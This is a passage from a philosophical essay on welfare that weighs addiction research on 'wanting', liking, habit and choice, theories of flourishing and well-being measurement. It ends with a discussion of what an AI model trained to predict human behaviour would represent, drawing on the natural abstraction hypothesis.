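Incentive-sensitization theory predicts this, but the result is less clear than it sounds. Relative to the other drinkers, the estimated rise in liking was about half as large as the rise in wanting, so liking may well have increased too, in a group too small to show it. King and colleagues report no direct test of whether wanting rose more than liking. About half of the 39 had only a mild form of the disorder. The people who most enjoyed alcohol in their twenties were also the most likely to have a problem with it in their thirties, so liking may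 help start an addiction even if it doesn't explain why the addiction grows.

File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, surveyed 749 people online about four kinds of substance and ten activities, including gambling, shopping and social media. Participants imagined situations such as sitting in front of their favorite alcoholic drink, then rated how good they would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. Those with more severe problems gave higher willpower ratings but not higher pleasure ratings.

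I would be easy to make too much of this.

The main analysis used only the activity with the largest gap between each person's two ratings, a choice that favors the theory. Willpower is also an odd measure of "wanting", because someone who sees no reason to resist a drink needs no willpower. The question may instead measure how much "wanting" conflicts with a considered desire.

Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave saline and the other a dose of cocaine so low that it produced no pleasure, no arousal and no detectable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo,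 although they wouldn't work for a real placebo.

Robinson and Berridge regard this as "wanting" without any conscious desire or pleasure. The users certainly pursued the drug without reporting pleasure, but they might have learned to press the button without the dose making them "want" anything.

The best evidence about cause comes from patients with Parkinson's disease who take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45% of them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. That upper estimate counts urges, not addictions. Patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to have behavioral addictions, so the disease itself is unlikely to be the cause.

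Some patients also crave levodopa, another Parkinson's drug, and visit several neurologists to get more than their prescribed dose. They don't like it more than other patients do. In a brain imaging study, the amount of dopamine that levodopa released in these patients correlated with how compulsively they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

These cases are strong evidence that raising dopamine signals can give a person new compulsions. They are weaker evidence about pleasure, because the comparison of liking covers only the medication, not gambling or shopping. A patient who starts playing slot machines might enjoy them more than he used to.

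Some brain scans seem to contradict the theory because they show that people with addictions have fewer dopamine receptors of one type, or a weaker dopamine response. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause the loss of receptors, and that people don't usually take drugs in a scanner. Cocaine users did show strong dopamine responses when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not without it. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can blame the setting for any weak response.

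### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, located the problem in learning instead. Prediction errors for an ordinary reward fade with experience, but Redish supposed that an addictive drug, by raising dopamine directly, adds an amount D to the error that no expectation can cancel:

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

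The "max" means that the error is whichever of the two quantities is larger, so after a dose it never falls below D.

In the smoker example, the reward is again 10 and the learning fraction is one tenth, and D is 2. The table shows the value of the packet as she goes on smoking. The middle column shows what that value would be if the drug added 2 to the reward, without the "max".

| Cigarettes smoked | No drug effect | D added, but learning can cancel it | Redish's model |
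|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 206.6 |

In Redish's model, the packet's value passes 10 after about 17 cigarettes, and each one after that adds 0.2. After 1,000 cigarettes, or 50 days at a pack a day, the packet is worth more than 200, although the reward from smoking is still 10. The value would keep rising even if the reward were zero. The model fits at least as well as unconscious "wanting" does with the cocaine users who worked for a dose they couldn't feel.

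The model predicts that a learning effect called blocking should not occur with cocaine. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter starts turning on a light along with the tone. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from. If cocaine always produces an error of at least D, a light added in the same way should gain value every time it comes before the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this and found that blocking occurred anyway.

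That is a serious problem for the idea of an error that learning can never cancel. It is less of a problem for the middle column, where the drug makes its cues somewhat overvalued but the overvaluation then stops growing.

The model also struggles with sudden changes, such as the effect of amphetamine on rats' responses to a familiar cue in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because a stored value can change only through further experience. Relapse is hard to explain too. When Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave artificial agents a recurring drug bonus inspired by Redish's model, a large enough bonus made them abandon their goal, but they recovered once it was gone. Many people don't. (Prasad added the bonus to the reward and not to the error, so this isn't an exact test.)

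Redish moved to a broader view in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008), which treats addiction as a failure that can arise at various points in decision-making.

A newer version of the model is meant to explain why people keep taking a drug they say isn't worth it. Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simulate an agent with several levels of control, from general plans at the top to specific movements at the bottom. Each level learns from the one above it, and the drug adds its bonus to the error at each level. All the levels come to assign food the same value, but the lower levels value the drug more than the upper ones do. The agent can therefore assign the drug a low value as a general plan but a high value as the next action. The simulation shows that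 such a conflict could arise this way, but not that it does in the smoker.

### Relief, habit and choice

George Koob has developed the older idea about withdrawal into a theory of how the brain adapts to drugs. He thinks that people first take a drug for pleasure, but that their brain's reward systems then become less responsive and its stress systems more so, until they take the drug mainly for relief. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief, and add that withdrawal may itself increase "wanting". They deny that relief is the main cause of addiction, since people relapse even when they aren't in distress.

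The theory should apply best to problem drinkers who are also depressed. *Real-Time Assessment of Alcohol Reward, Stimulation, and Negative Affect* (2025), a study by the same Chicago group, had 221 people rate their feelings on their phones during three hours of ordinary drinking. The 120 with alcohol use disorder averaged 8.5 drinks. Their enjoyment and stimulation stayed high for most of the three hours, whether or not they were depressed. Alcohol relieved bad moods only slightly, both in people with the disorder and in those without it.

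So relief had not replaced pleasure, at least in these drinkers. But they were all 35 or younger, and Koob's later stage may take longer to develop. The study also excluded anyone who currently wanted to stop drinking, which left out the people whose drinking most conflicts with their considered desires.

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins emphasize habit. In their view, people first take a drug for its effects, but with repetition the cues come to trigger the behavior directly, whether or not the person still values the result. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. He had finished his apple and lit up without noticing, and the visitor pointed out that he was smoking as he spoke.

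Habit explains that cigarette very well, but it is a much worse explanation when someone has to plan how to raise money, find a new dealer and negotiate a price. Everitt and his colleagues have suggested that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality, but Robinson and Berridge reply that this reintroduces motivation into the explanation. Robbins has compared the urge to a tic in Tourette's syndrome, which needn't involve motivation, but a tic seems a poor comparison for crossing town at midnight to buy drugs.

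A third group of researchers thinks that drug use is goal-directed. The psychologist Lee Hogarth argues that people with addictions choose drugs because they value them very highly, especially when they feel bad. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) reviews evidence for this view. More dependent people choose drugs over other rewards more often, but their choices still depend on how large each reward is, how long it takes to arrive and how much effort it requires. A bad mood can also cancel the effect of having had enough. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked became less likely to choose tobacco over food, unless the researchers had put them in a bad mood, in which case they chose tobacco more often.

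Manu also draws on the philosopher Hanna Pickard, who describes addiction as fragile agency rather than the absence of agency. Drugs can give people a routine, a social circle or a way to cope when they have few others. Even rats with long experience of drugs tend to choose another rat's company over a dose when they can have either. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that drugs simply take over the brain. The idea that drugs help people cope fits less well with the small relief that the Chicago drinkers reported, although a person may drink because she expects relief but get little.

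Gene Heyman goes further and sees addiction as a choice rather than a disease, according to *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"* (Lewis, 2011), a review of his book. The smoker might reasonably judge that tonight's cigarette is better than none. She can make that judgment every night for twenty years and end up with a life of smoking that she would never have chosen as a whole. Economists have built formal models of this kind of choice, including some in which cues distort it. The best evidence for Heyman's view is that many people quit without treatment, often when their circumstances improve.

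Robinson and Berridge accept that addicted people can respond to incentives and resist temptation, but they deny that this makes their choices ordinary. They think starvation is a better comparison for addiction than Aristotle's example of compulsion, a man carried off by the wind who contributes nothing to where he goes. A starving person can refuse food many times, but few could refuse it every time, and for an addicted person one failure may be enough for a relapse.

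These explanations are largely compatible, and different ones probably apply to different people, or to the same person on different days. Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, call incentive sensitization "useful, but incomplete", because it explains little about what normally restrains motivation. They suggest that frustration eventually makes most people give up on something they can't get, and that in some drug users it stops doing so. Nobody has yet tested this directly, but they are right that a strong pull only partly explains why someone gives in to it.

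### Desire or only "wanting"?

Addiction looks like a real example of Parfit's imaginary drug, which creates an intense desire but no pleasure. When a smoker satisfies her strongest desire by having a cigarette, her life seems to go no better. So perhaps welfare doesn't consist in getting what we desire.

The argument succeeds against a theory on which every motivational pull counts toward welfare in proportion to its strength. If the cocaine users who pressed a button they thought worthless had a desire at all, it is hard to believe that satisfying it did them any good. But a desire theorist can agree and, like Heathwood, leave "wanting" out of welfare. Addiction then shows that "wanting" is different from considered desire, which is important but compatible with most of the desire theory.

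How much a smoker's behavior shows about desire and welfare also depends on why she smokes. She could behave the same way for different reasons, and her behavior would be evidence of different things in each case.

| Why she lights the cigarette | What this reveals about its value to her |
|---|---|
| Sensitized "wanting" | Very little, beyond the strength of the cue's pull |
| Withdrawal | It relieves some discomfort |
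| Habit | Almost nothing, since she may not have noticed lighting it |
| Choice under distress | She expects to feel better than she would without it |
| Choice with a short view | She prefers this cigarette to none now, not smoking to quitting |

In the second and fourth cases, the cigarette may do her some good, even if smoking as a whole harms her. Taking it away and offering nothing in its place would leave her with the withdrawal or the distress. The argument against desire theories is therefore strongest if incentive-sensitization theory is correct, and much weaker if Koob or Hogarth is.

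Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, defend what they call a middle path. They agree that people have little direct control over their dopamine systems. But people also have little control over their perceptual systems, and they can still decide how to act on what they see. Similarly, a smoker may be unable to stop a packet of cigarettes from attracting her but still be able to affect whether she reaches for it. On this view, her craving influences her choices but doesn't determine all of them.

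The middle path seems the most sensible reading of the evidence, but it makes her behavior harder to interpret. An observer could take her smoking at face value if addiction were ordinary choice, or, if it were pure compulsion, ignore her smoking and look only at what she does when no cigarettes are around. On the middle path, her behavior reflects both "wanting" and considered desire, in proportions that vary with the setting and her mood.

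Asking the smoker what she wants on reflection doesn't fully solve the problem, because craving can affect reflection too. Robinson and Berridge say that a motivational compulsion distorts the process of choosing and so drives the choice. In the evening, with cigarettes on the table, she may sincerely conclude that this is a bad week to quit, then think the next morning that this was an excuse. A desire theorist, like most people, would probably trust her morning judgment, but facts about the dopamine system don't explain why it should count for more. The theorist needs a standard for when a person is thinking clearly about her own good.

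People who don't want to quit are a harder case. In the ten-year study by King and colleagues, 49% of the people with alcohol use disorder had sought help or seriously considered it. Some of the rest may like drinking, "want" it and endorse it on reflection, so a desire theorist can't appeal to a conflict between these attitudes. If drinking is still bad for them, she has to point to other desires that it frustrates, perhaps for health or a stable marriage. A hedonist has to point to later suffering, because the pleasure of drinking is real and may not fade. A perfectionist can simply say that drinking damages their health, abilities and relationships, but she has to explain why that damage is bad for someone who would rather drink.

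## Whether flourishing has a basis in the brain

A perfectionist says that drinking damages health, abilities and relationships. These goods may belong together because they depend on each other, so losing one tends to weaken the rest. If so, flourishing might be a property cluster with its own mechanism, distinct from both "wanting" and liking.

Richard Boyd, who developed the idea of property clusters, proposed something close to this. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, he starts from human needs, which he thinks probably include friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. The goods that satisfy these needs support one another, provided people pursue them in moderation. Social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education also help these goods occur together. He compares this to designing a car, where economy, performance and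 comfort can conflict, but a good engineer finds ways to improve them together.

Boyd offers this as an account of moral goodness, which is broader than one person's welfare. He doesn't defend it against rival accounts, and he admits it depends on optimistic claims about human potential. He also thinks people can discover which goods belong in the cluster only by living in different ways. For example, nobody could have learned how much people need art until some of them had the leisure to make it.

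### Bishop's network theory

The philosopher Michael Bishop (2012), in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, turned a similar idea into a theory of welfare. He describes a woman called Felicity, who has a happy relationship, close friends, a successful career and a sport she enjoys. He thinks these go together because each helps to cause the others. One loop runs like this:

1. Felicity plays racquetball, which keeps her fit and puts her in a good mood.
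2. Her good mood makes her friendlier. In experiments, people in a good mood were more likely to start a conversation with a stranger, and they rated job candidates more highly.
3. Other people respond well to her. Those who report more positive feelings make a better impression on the people they meet, and even on strangers who watch the meeting on video.
4. Her friends support her, which helps her succeed at work.
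5. Success improves her mood and confidence, and she keeps playing racquetball.

Bishop calls a self-sustaining set of states like this a positive causal network. On his theory, Felicity's welfare depends on how robust her network is, meaning how well it would survive hard times. He thinks hedonism is roughly right, because pleasure may be the best single sign of a robust network. He thinks desire theories are roughly right too, because well-informed people mostly want things that strengthen their networks.

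Experiments support the second step of the loop, but the evidence for the third is correlational, so people may be happy because others already like them. Bishop calls his diagram of such a network an idealized hypothesis and says some of its links may turn out to be wrong.

He also says little about how strong the links are, which affects whether the loop can sustain itself. If each link passed on half of any change, a 10-point improvement in Felicity's mood would pass through her friendliness, her friendships and her work, and add only about 0.6 points when it reached her mood again. A loop that weak would hardly sustain itself. Many loops running side by side might sustain themselves better, but that would need separate evidence.

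A network can also sustain itself without being good for anyone. In the blog post *Feelin' Groovy*, Bishop gives the example of Scrooge, who stays sullen as he keeps getting richer. Bishop therefore counts a network as positive only if it contains relatively many states that feel good, that lead to good feelings, or that the person or her culture values.

The theory relies heavily on this condition. If the smoker had met her closest friends on cigarette breaks, in a culture that admired smokers, her smoking might have belonged to a positive network. Causal facts settle whether her habits form a network, but whether it is positive depends partly on what she and her neighbors happen to value. So even if self-sustaining networks are a natural kind, the line between good and bad ones looks more like a welfare criterion that Bishop has chosen.

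Another objection concerns Sam, who has everything Felicity has, but by luck, with no causal links among the parts. Bishop replies that Sam has fragments of a network, and that fragments also count toward welfare. A fragment is a state that could be part of a network for someone like him, so a friend would not be a fragment for a misanthrope who can't enjoy friendship. This answer is sensible about Sam but weakens the theory. If Sam is nearly as well off as Felicity today, the causal links explain why her good life will probably last, but not why it is good.

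Bishop accepts that his theory will sometimes conflict with people's intuitions. He thinks we should adopt it anyway if it makes the best sense of all the evidence, including psychologists' findings, because philosophers' intuitions also conflict with each other. For example, some philosophers think that posthumous fame benefits a person who wanted it, and others don't. This disagreement is a good reason to look beyond intuition, but psychologists' findings about which states cause which can't show whether those states are good for the person in them.

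### Alexandrova's doubts about a single concept

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts that there is one thing for such a theory to describe. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, she argues that the meaning of "well-being" changes with the setting. If a development economist, a doctor and a close friend all ask whether the smoker is doing well, the economist may want to know whether she has enough to live on, the doctor whether she can climb the stairs, and the friend whether she is glad of how her life has turned out. They consider different goods and set different thresholds. Researchers also choose goods and thresholds to suit the group they are studying, such as people with diabetes, when they write a questionnaire, and Alexandrova thinks they cannot use a general theory of welfare to judge whether it is a good one.

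Alexandrova (2017) also argues, in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, that any measure of well-being contains a value judgment. She describes a dispute over whether to measure a nation's well-being by the balance of good feelings over bad ones, by people's satisfaction with their lives, or by their access to resources. The choice can matter. Around the time of the Arab Spring, the economies of Egypt and Tunisia were growing steadily while life satisfaction there was falling. Martin Seligman has said that his research describes what people do without prescribing anything. Alexandrova answers that a researcher who picks out certain emotions as relevant to well-being has already made a value judgment.

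Her claim about meaning is controversial, and *Against Contextualism About Prudential Discourse* rejects it. The doctor and the friend might share one concept but focus on different parts of what it covers, as a mechanic and a painter look at different parts of the same car. Boyd likewise holds that people who define a term differently may still refer to the same kind.

Flourishing could be a natural kind even if Alexandrova is right about the word "well-being". The word "jade" covers two minerals, each of which is a natural kind, and "well-being" might similarly cover several things, one of which is a network like Felicity's. Alexandrova's point about value judgments is harder to answer. A researcher who discovered such a network could call it well-being or merely resilience, and more data about the network would not settle which name was right.

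### Separating purpose from pleasure

Psychologists usually measure two sorts of well-being. Pleasure-based scales measure how satisfied people are with their lives and how often they feel good or bad. The best-known purpose-based scale covers self-acceptance, relationships, autonomy, competence, purpose and personal growth. If flourishing is more than pleasure, some people should score much higher on one sort of scale than on the other.

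How much hedonic and eudaimonic well-being differ depends on how researchers analyze survey answers. *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being* (Baselmans and Bartels, 2018) cites studies that found correlations between 0.81 and 0.92, and one that used a less restrictive method and found 0.60. The higher correlations imply that the two share 66 to 85% of their variation, and the lowest implies 36%. The more restrictive methods typically assume that each question reflects only one kind of well-being. If a question reflects both, as one about enjoying time with friends plausibly does, these methods make the two kinds look more alike than they are.

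David Disabato and colleagues argued in 2016 that researchers can't tell the two types of well-being apart. Results from several countries suggest that they are distinct. *Measuring well being* (2017), which compares Seligman's five-part model with ordinary measures of happiness and satisfaction, cites Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples in which no correlation between the types exceeded 0.71. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* reports that autonomy, growth and purpose group together, apart from good feelings and satisfaction. Relationships, self-acceptance and competence belong less clearly with autonomy, growth and purpose.

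If Disabato is right, the correlation between the two scales is close to 1 after correction for measurement error. The correction divides the observed correlation by the scales' reliability, which is roughly how closely people's scores match when they answer the same scale twice. If both scales have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.72 ÷ 0.8 = 0.9. An observed correlation of 0.8 becomes 1, which means the scales differ only by random error.

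That could mean that purpose and pleasure are one kind, or that the questionnaires measure them poorly. People judge their own lives on both questionnaires, so someone who is cheerful that day or likes to give positive answers may score high on everything. The correction removes random error but not this kind.

Two separate things that share their causes can also have a correlation near 1. The lengths of people's left and right legs are almost perfectly correlated, but a surgeon can lengthen one without changing the other. To find out whether purpose and pleasure are separate, researchers would have to change one and see what happens to the other, as they did when they depleted dopamine in rats. Questionnaires given once to many people can't settle this.

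### Genes

Genetic data avoid part of the problem with questionnaires. Baselmans and Bartels analyzed data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, using about 108,000 people's ratings of how meaningful their lives felt and about 222,000 people's ratings of how happy they were. The two ratings correlated at 0.53. Their genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genetic variants influence both, was 0.78. The genetic correlation between two versions of the happiness question was 0.99.

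The genetic correlation between meaning and happiness was 0.78, compared with 0.99 between the two happiness questions. This difference is some of the best evidence that meaning and happiness are partly separate. If they were the same thing, their genetic correlation should also have been about 0.99, because random error in people's answers reduces an ordinary correlation but should largely cancel out of a genetic one.

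Still, 0.78 is a large overlap, and meaning and happiness had similar genetic correlations with other traits. The genetic correlation with neuroticism, for example, was −0.45 for meaning and −0.58 for happiness. The overlap could also arise without a common mechanism, if a sense of meaning made people happy or happiness made their lives feel meaningful. Baselmans and Bartels couldn't test this with their data, but they cite other studies with stronger evidence that purpose increases happiness than the reverse.

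They also had only one question about meaning, which measures a small part of flourishing. The smoker could find her life very meaningful and still be lonely and short of breath.

Purpose-based and pleasure-based well-being may also differ in their links to gene activity. *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity*, a 2015 paper, reports that people with more purpose-based well-being show less of a pattern of gene activity associated with adversity. Pleasure-based well-being had no such link apart from its overlap with purpose. However, Baselmans and Bartels note that the first report of this difference drew substantial criticism and that the same researchers later replicated only part of it.

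### Brain scans

Researchers have had little success finding well-being in the brain. *A systematic review of the neural correlates of well-being* (2023) covers 56 studies, which link well-being to a wide range of brain regions. Few of the results were replicated, and some studies found opposite relationships between the same brain measure and well-being. The review suggests that most samples were too small, and that many regions may each have a small effect.

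Suppose the true correlation between well-being and the size of some brain region is 0.03. A study would need nearly 9,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In a study of 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so any significant result for this region would be at least nine times as large as the true correlation and could easily have the wrong sign.

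*Wellbeing and brain structure* reports results from about 39,000 people in UK Biobank. The results were somewhat fragile, because some associations were no longer statistically significant in a subsample of about 20,000, although their size and direction stayed consistent.

Luo, Lay and colleagues (2025) think earlier reviews missed something by leaving out scans of people performing tasks. In *Human neural correlates of emotional well-being (EWB)*, they combined 16 such experiments, with 13 to 111 people in each, and found that well-being was associated with activity in the left pallidum. They also combined seven studies of brain structure and found no region consistently associated with well-being.

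The pallidum result isn't good evidence for a third thing, though it is interesting because the ventral pallidum contains one of the hotspots for liking. The five experiments that reported a result in the pallidum came from only three papers. Their participants won money, made decisions or judged their own personalities, and filled in scales of mood, happiness or life satisfaction. Only two of the 16 experiments used a scale of purpose-based well-being, and neither reported a result in the pallidum. Luo and colleagues may only have found that happier people respond more strongly to rewards.

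*Individual differences in wellbeing are supported by separable sets* suggests that well-being depends on several brain networks whose importance varies from person to person. If people flourish in different ways, averaging their brain data could hide all of them, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The paper also criticizes the artificial tasks used in many studies, which have involved playing cards, video games and robot arms.

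### An equation for momentary happiness

Researchers have a much more precise account of how happy people feel from minute to minute. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people to choose between sure payments and gambles, and to rate their happiness every few rounds. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, cites their finding that recent prediction errors strongly predicted the ratings. Their equation has this form:

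happiness = w₀ + w₁ΣγᵏCR + w₂ΣγᵏEV + w₃ΣγᵏRPE

CR is a sure payment that the person chose, EV is the expected value of a gamble that she chose, and RPE is the prediction error, the amount by which the gamble paid more or less than its expected value. The sums (Σ) run over recent rounds, k is the number of rounds since each one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older rounds count for less. The four weights differ from person to person, and w₀ is how happy she is when nothing has happened lately.

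Suppose w₀ is 50, w₁ and w₂ are both 2, w₃ is 4, and γ is 0.5. In the previous round she took a sure £4, which now counts as £2. The table shows three ways the latest round could go.

| Latest round | Sure payments | Expected value | Prediction error | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a coin toss for £10 or nothing | 2 | 5 | +5 | 50 + 4 + 10 + 20 = 84 |
| Loses the same toss | 2 | 5 | −5 | 50 + 4 + 10 − 20 = 44 |
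| Takes a sure £10 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 50 + 24 = 74 |

With these weights, £10 makes her happier if she wins it by luck than if she could count on it. But after five more rounds in which nothing happens, her happiness is back to about 50 or 51 in all three cases.

The equation describes how happiness varies around the constant w₀, but not what determines w₀. A person's friendships, health and sense of purpose presumably affect her happiness mostly through that constant. Two people could therefore have the same weights for gambling and very different lives. The ratings also measure only how people feel at the time, so even an equation that predicted them perfectly would be a theory of welfare only if hedonism were true.

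Prediction errors would be an odd thing to maximize over a lifetime anyway. Gershman proposes that people choose goals by the prediction errors they expect on the way, which would explain why someone who finishes a maze doesn't stay at the exit. In a simple form of his model, the total error still to come is the true value of a person's situation minus her estimate of it. If the true value is 10 and she expects 6, the total is 4. Once she learns that the value is 10, the total is 0, even though her situation is just as good as before.

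This helps explain why people often prefer rising pay to falling pay, even when the rising pay totals less. It also shows why someone who wanted the smoker's life to go well shouldn't simply maximize her pleasant surprises, because he could do that by making her expect the worst.

### Reward as evidence about values

People sometimes say they thought they wanted something, then tried it and found it disappointing. John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They think people have beliefs about their own values, and that rewards are evidence for or against those beliefs. If they are right, the mind may contain a third quantity besides "wanting" and liking, which neither of them measures directly.

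Their example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Someone tries it without knowing what it is, enjoys it, and concludes that it's good. When she learns what she ate, she feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. Somebody tells her it's healthy, so she raises her opinion again without feeling anything in particular. Finally, she reflects that people have a built-in aversion to eating insects, and decides that her disgust is weak evidence of what she values.

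The last step is ordinary reasoning about evidence. Suppose she is 80% confident that the dish is good by her own standards. If a good dish would disgust her 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, her disgust should reduce her confidence to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Then she remembers the aversion and realizes that even a good dish made of insects would disgust her 80% of the time. Her confidence should now be 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.18), or 78%, close to the original 80%.

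Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar view from a puzzle about reinforcement learning. In the standard theory, reward both trains the agent and is its goal, but he thinks nothing in people plays both roles. Built-in signals, such as those from food or injury, could train people. But if they were also the goal, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered the positive ones, and people can see on reflection that it wouldn't be. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, are a more plausible account of what people aim at, but then the theory has to explain how people learn them.

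His solution is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, that the mind estimates and tries to maximize. He compares this to vision. Light on the retina helps you estimate how far away a tree is, but your estimate is about the tree, not your retina. A drug that triggers reward signals directly is then like an optical illusion. This fits the smoker well, because her craving persists after she has decided that smoking isn't worth it, just as an illusion can still look real after you know it's false.

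The question is whether the mind finds basic value or only projects it. De Font-Reaulx shows that a learner's estimates will settle on basic value under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that basic value is a fixed quantity. It also requires that the signals not be systematically misleading. If basic value were healthy eating and the signal were sweetness, the learner's estimates would never settle on basic value.

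He acknowledges this limit. He imagines a man named Kurt who tries to maximize holiness. A psychologist could explain everything Kurt does in terms of his estimates of holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy. Wentworth and Lorell similarly remark of beliefs in general that a confused person can have beliefs about where his dog is when he has no dog. So researchers might find the estimate in someone's brain and use it to predict her choices without finding anything that the estimate is true of.

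Rigoli's (2021) account in *The psychology of ultimate values* does not use the hidden quantity. He thinks people start with built-in rewards and punishments, such as food, pain, admiration and shame. They then work out which general purpose would bring the most reward across the situations they expect to face. In his example, Alexander the Great considers three purposes, each of which would lead him to act differently in each place. The table gives the probability, for each purpose and place, that his action will be rewarding.

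| Purpose | Battlefield | Palace | Public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

If he expects to spend equal time in each place, he chooses conquest. From then on he pursues conquest as an end rather than a means, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding.

The two accounts seem to differ about what happens when the rewards stop. If Alexander's soldiers stopped admiring him, de Font-Reaulx's theory implies that he should begin to doubt that he values conquest. On the simplest reading of Rigoli's account, he would carry on. People seem to do both, so we can't choose between the accounts from everyday experience. Rigoli's is simpler, but it has more trouble explaining someone who says she was wrong about her values all along, because on his view she could only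 have been wrong about what would be rewarding.

Either account might explain where considered desires come from, but neither shows that fulfilling them makes a life go well. For example, Alexander could have been right that he valued conquest and still have been better off as a philosopher.

### Flourishing and the four tests

The evidence that flourishing is separate from the other components of welfare is weaker than the evidence for "wanting" or liking. The genetic results and some of the questionnaires suggest that a sense of purpose is partly separate from pleasure, but they are not as strong as the evidence from drug experiments on rats. There is even less evidence about how flourishing relates to "wanting".

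Bishop's loops are the best candidate for a mechanism. They are plausible, but his evidence is mostly separate findings about individual links in the loops. It would help to know whether helping a person improve one part of their life usually improves the others, and whether the improvement lasts after the help stops.

Findings about well-being have a mixed record of holding up across times, settings and people. Extraversion predicted good feelings and life satisfaction ten years later, and good moods make people friendlier in the laboratory and seem to do so in ordinary life too. Findings about the brain, however, have mostly failed to hold up even from one group of volunteers to the next.

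It is hard to judge how broadly the cluster applies. Purpose and pleasure are partly separate in several countries, but careers and personal growth have no obvious counterpart in rats. The parts of the cluster also vary between people, since an act of mild daring may be good for an adventurous person and bad for a cautious one. A property cluster can tolerate some variation, but with too much, knowing what makes one person flourish does little to predict what will make another flourish.

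Flourishing is therefore a plausible property cluster, but not yet an established one, and there is very little evidence that it is a kind of brain state. It could be a property cluster without being a brain state, just as horses are a kind because of their common descent, which isn't inside any particular horse. Similarly, much of what keeps Felicity's life going well is outside her brain, including her friends, her job and, if Boyd is right, the laws and customs of her society.

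Someone who studied only brains would still learn a great deal about flourishing, because friendship and success affect the brain. But he could not confirm what caused those effects. As Bishop points out, success improves a person's mood only if she believes she has succeeded, and a false belief has the same effect. In the extreme case, someone in Nozick's experience machine could have exactly the experiences of someone who really has friends and a career.

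The brain also provides only part of the evidence about how robust a life is. Suppose two women are equally happy in their marriages, but one woman's husband is secretly planning to leave. Her network is much more fragile, yet brain scans of the women might show no relevant difference, so a researcher would have to look at the husbands to find it.

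## What a model trained to predict people would represent

An AI system need not be limited to brain scans. Its developers could also train it on what people buy, choose, write and say, and adjust it until it predicts what comes next. If it predicted the smoker almost perfectly, it might seem that it must know what is good for her. But "know" could mean four different things:

1. It contains the information. With enough work, someone could calculate her enjoyment from what the model stores.
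2. It holds a variable. Some number inside the model, or a simple combination of numbers, rises and falls with her enjoyment.
3. It uses the variable. If someone changed the number, the model's predictions would change too.
4. It marks the variable as welfare. The model treats this number, and not some other, as the measure of how well her life is going.

A simulation of every atom in the smoker's body would contain the information about her enjoyment without representing it explicitly. In *Alignment By Default*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a forest. A simulation of all its molecules would predict the forest perfectly, but nothing in the simulation would correspond to a tree until someone specified which molecules made up each one. Likewise, a simulated smoker would reach for the packet whenever the real one did, but an engineer could search the simulated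 atoms for years without finding her enjoyment.

A model can also hold a variable without using it. Researchers often look for variables with a probe, a small program trained to read some quantity from a model's internal activity. A successful probe is evidence that the model holds the variable, but the variable may have no effect on what the model does.

Training a model to predict people's behavior does not reward it for representing anything as welfare. A forecast that a smoker will buy a packet on Tuesday is equally accurate whether her welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied desire or health.

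### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Real models can't store every atom, so they have to summarize. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done most to develop, is about which summaries they will settle on. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
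- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but you only need its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Each atom's jiggling has effects too, but noise drowns them out before they reach the next gear. A learner with limited memory therefore does best to keep the angle and forget the jiggling. Because the gearbox determines which information reaches the other gears, a mechanic and a neural network should both end up tracking the angle.

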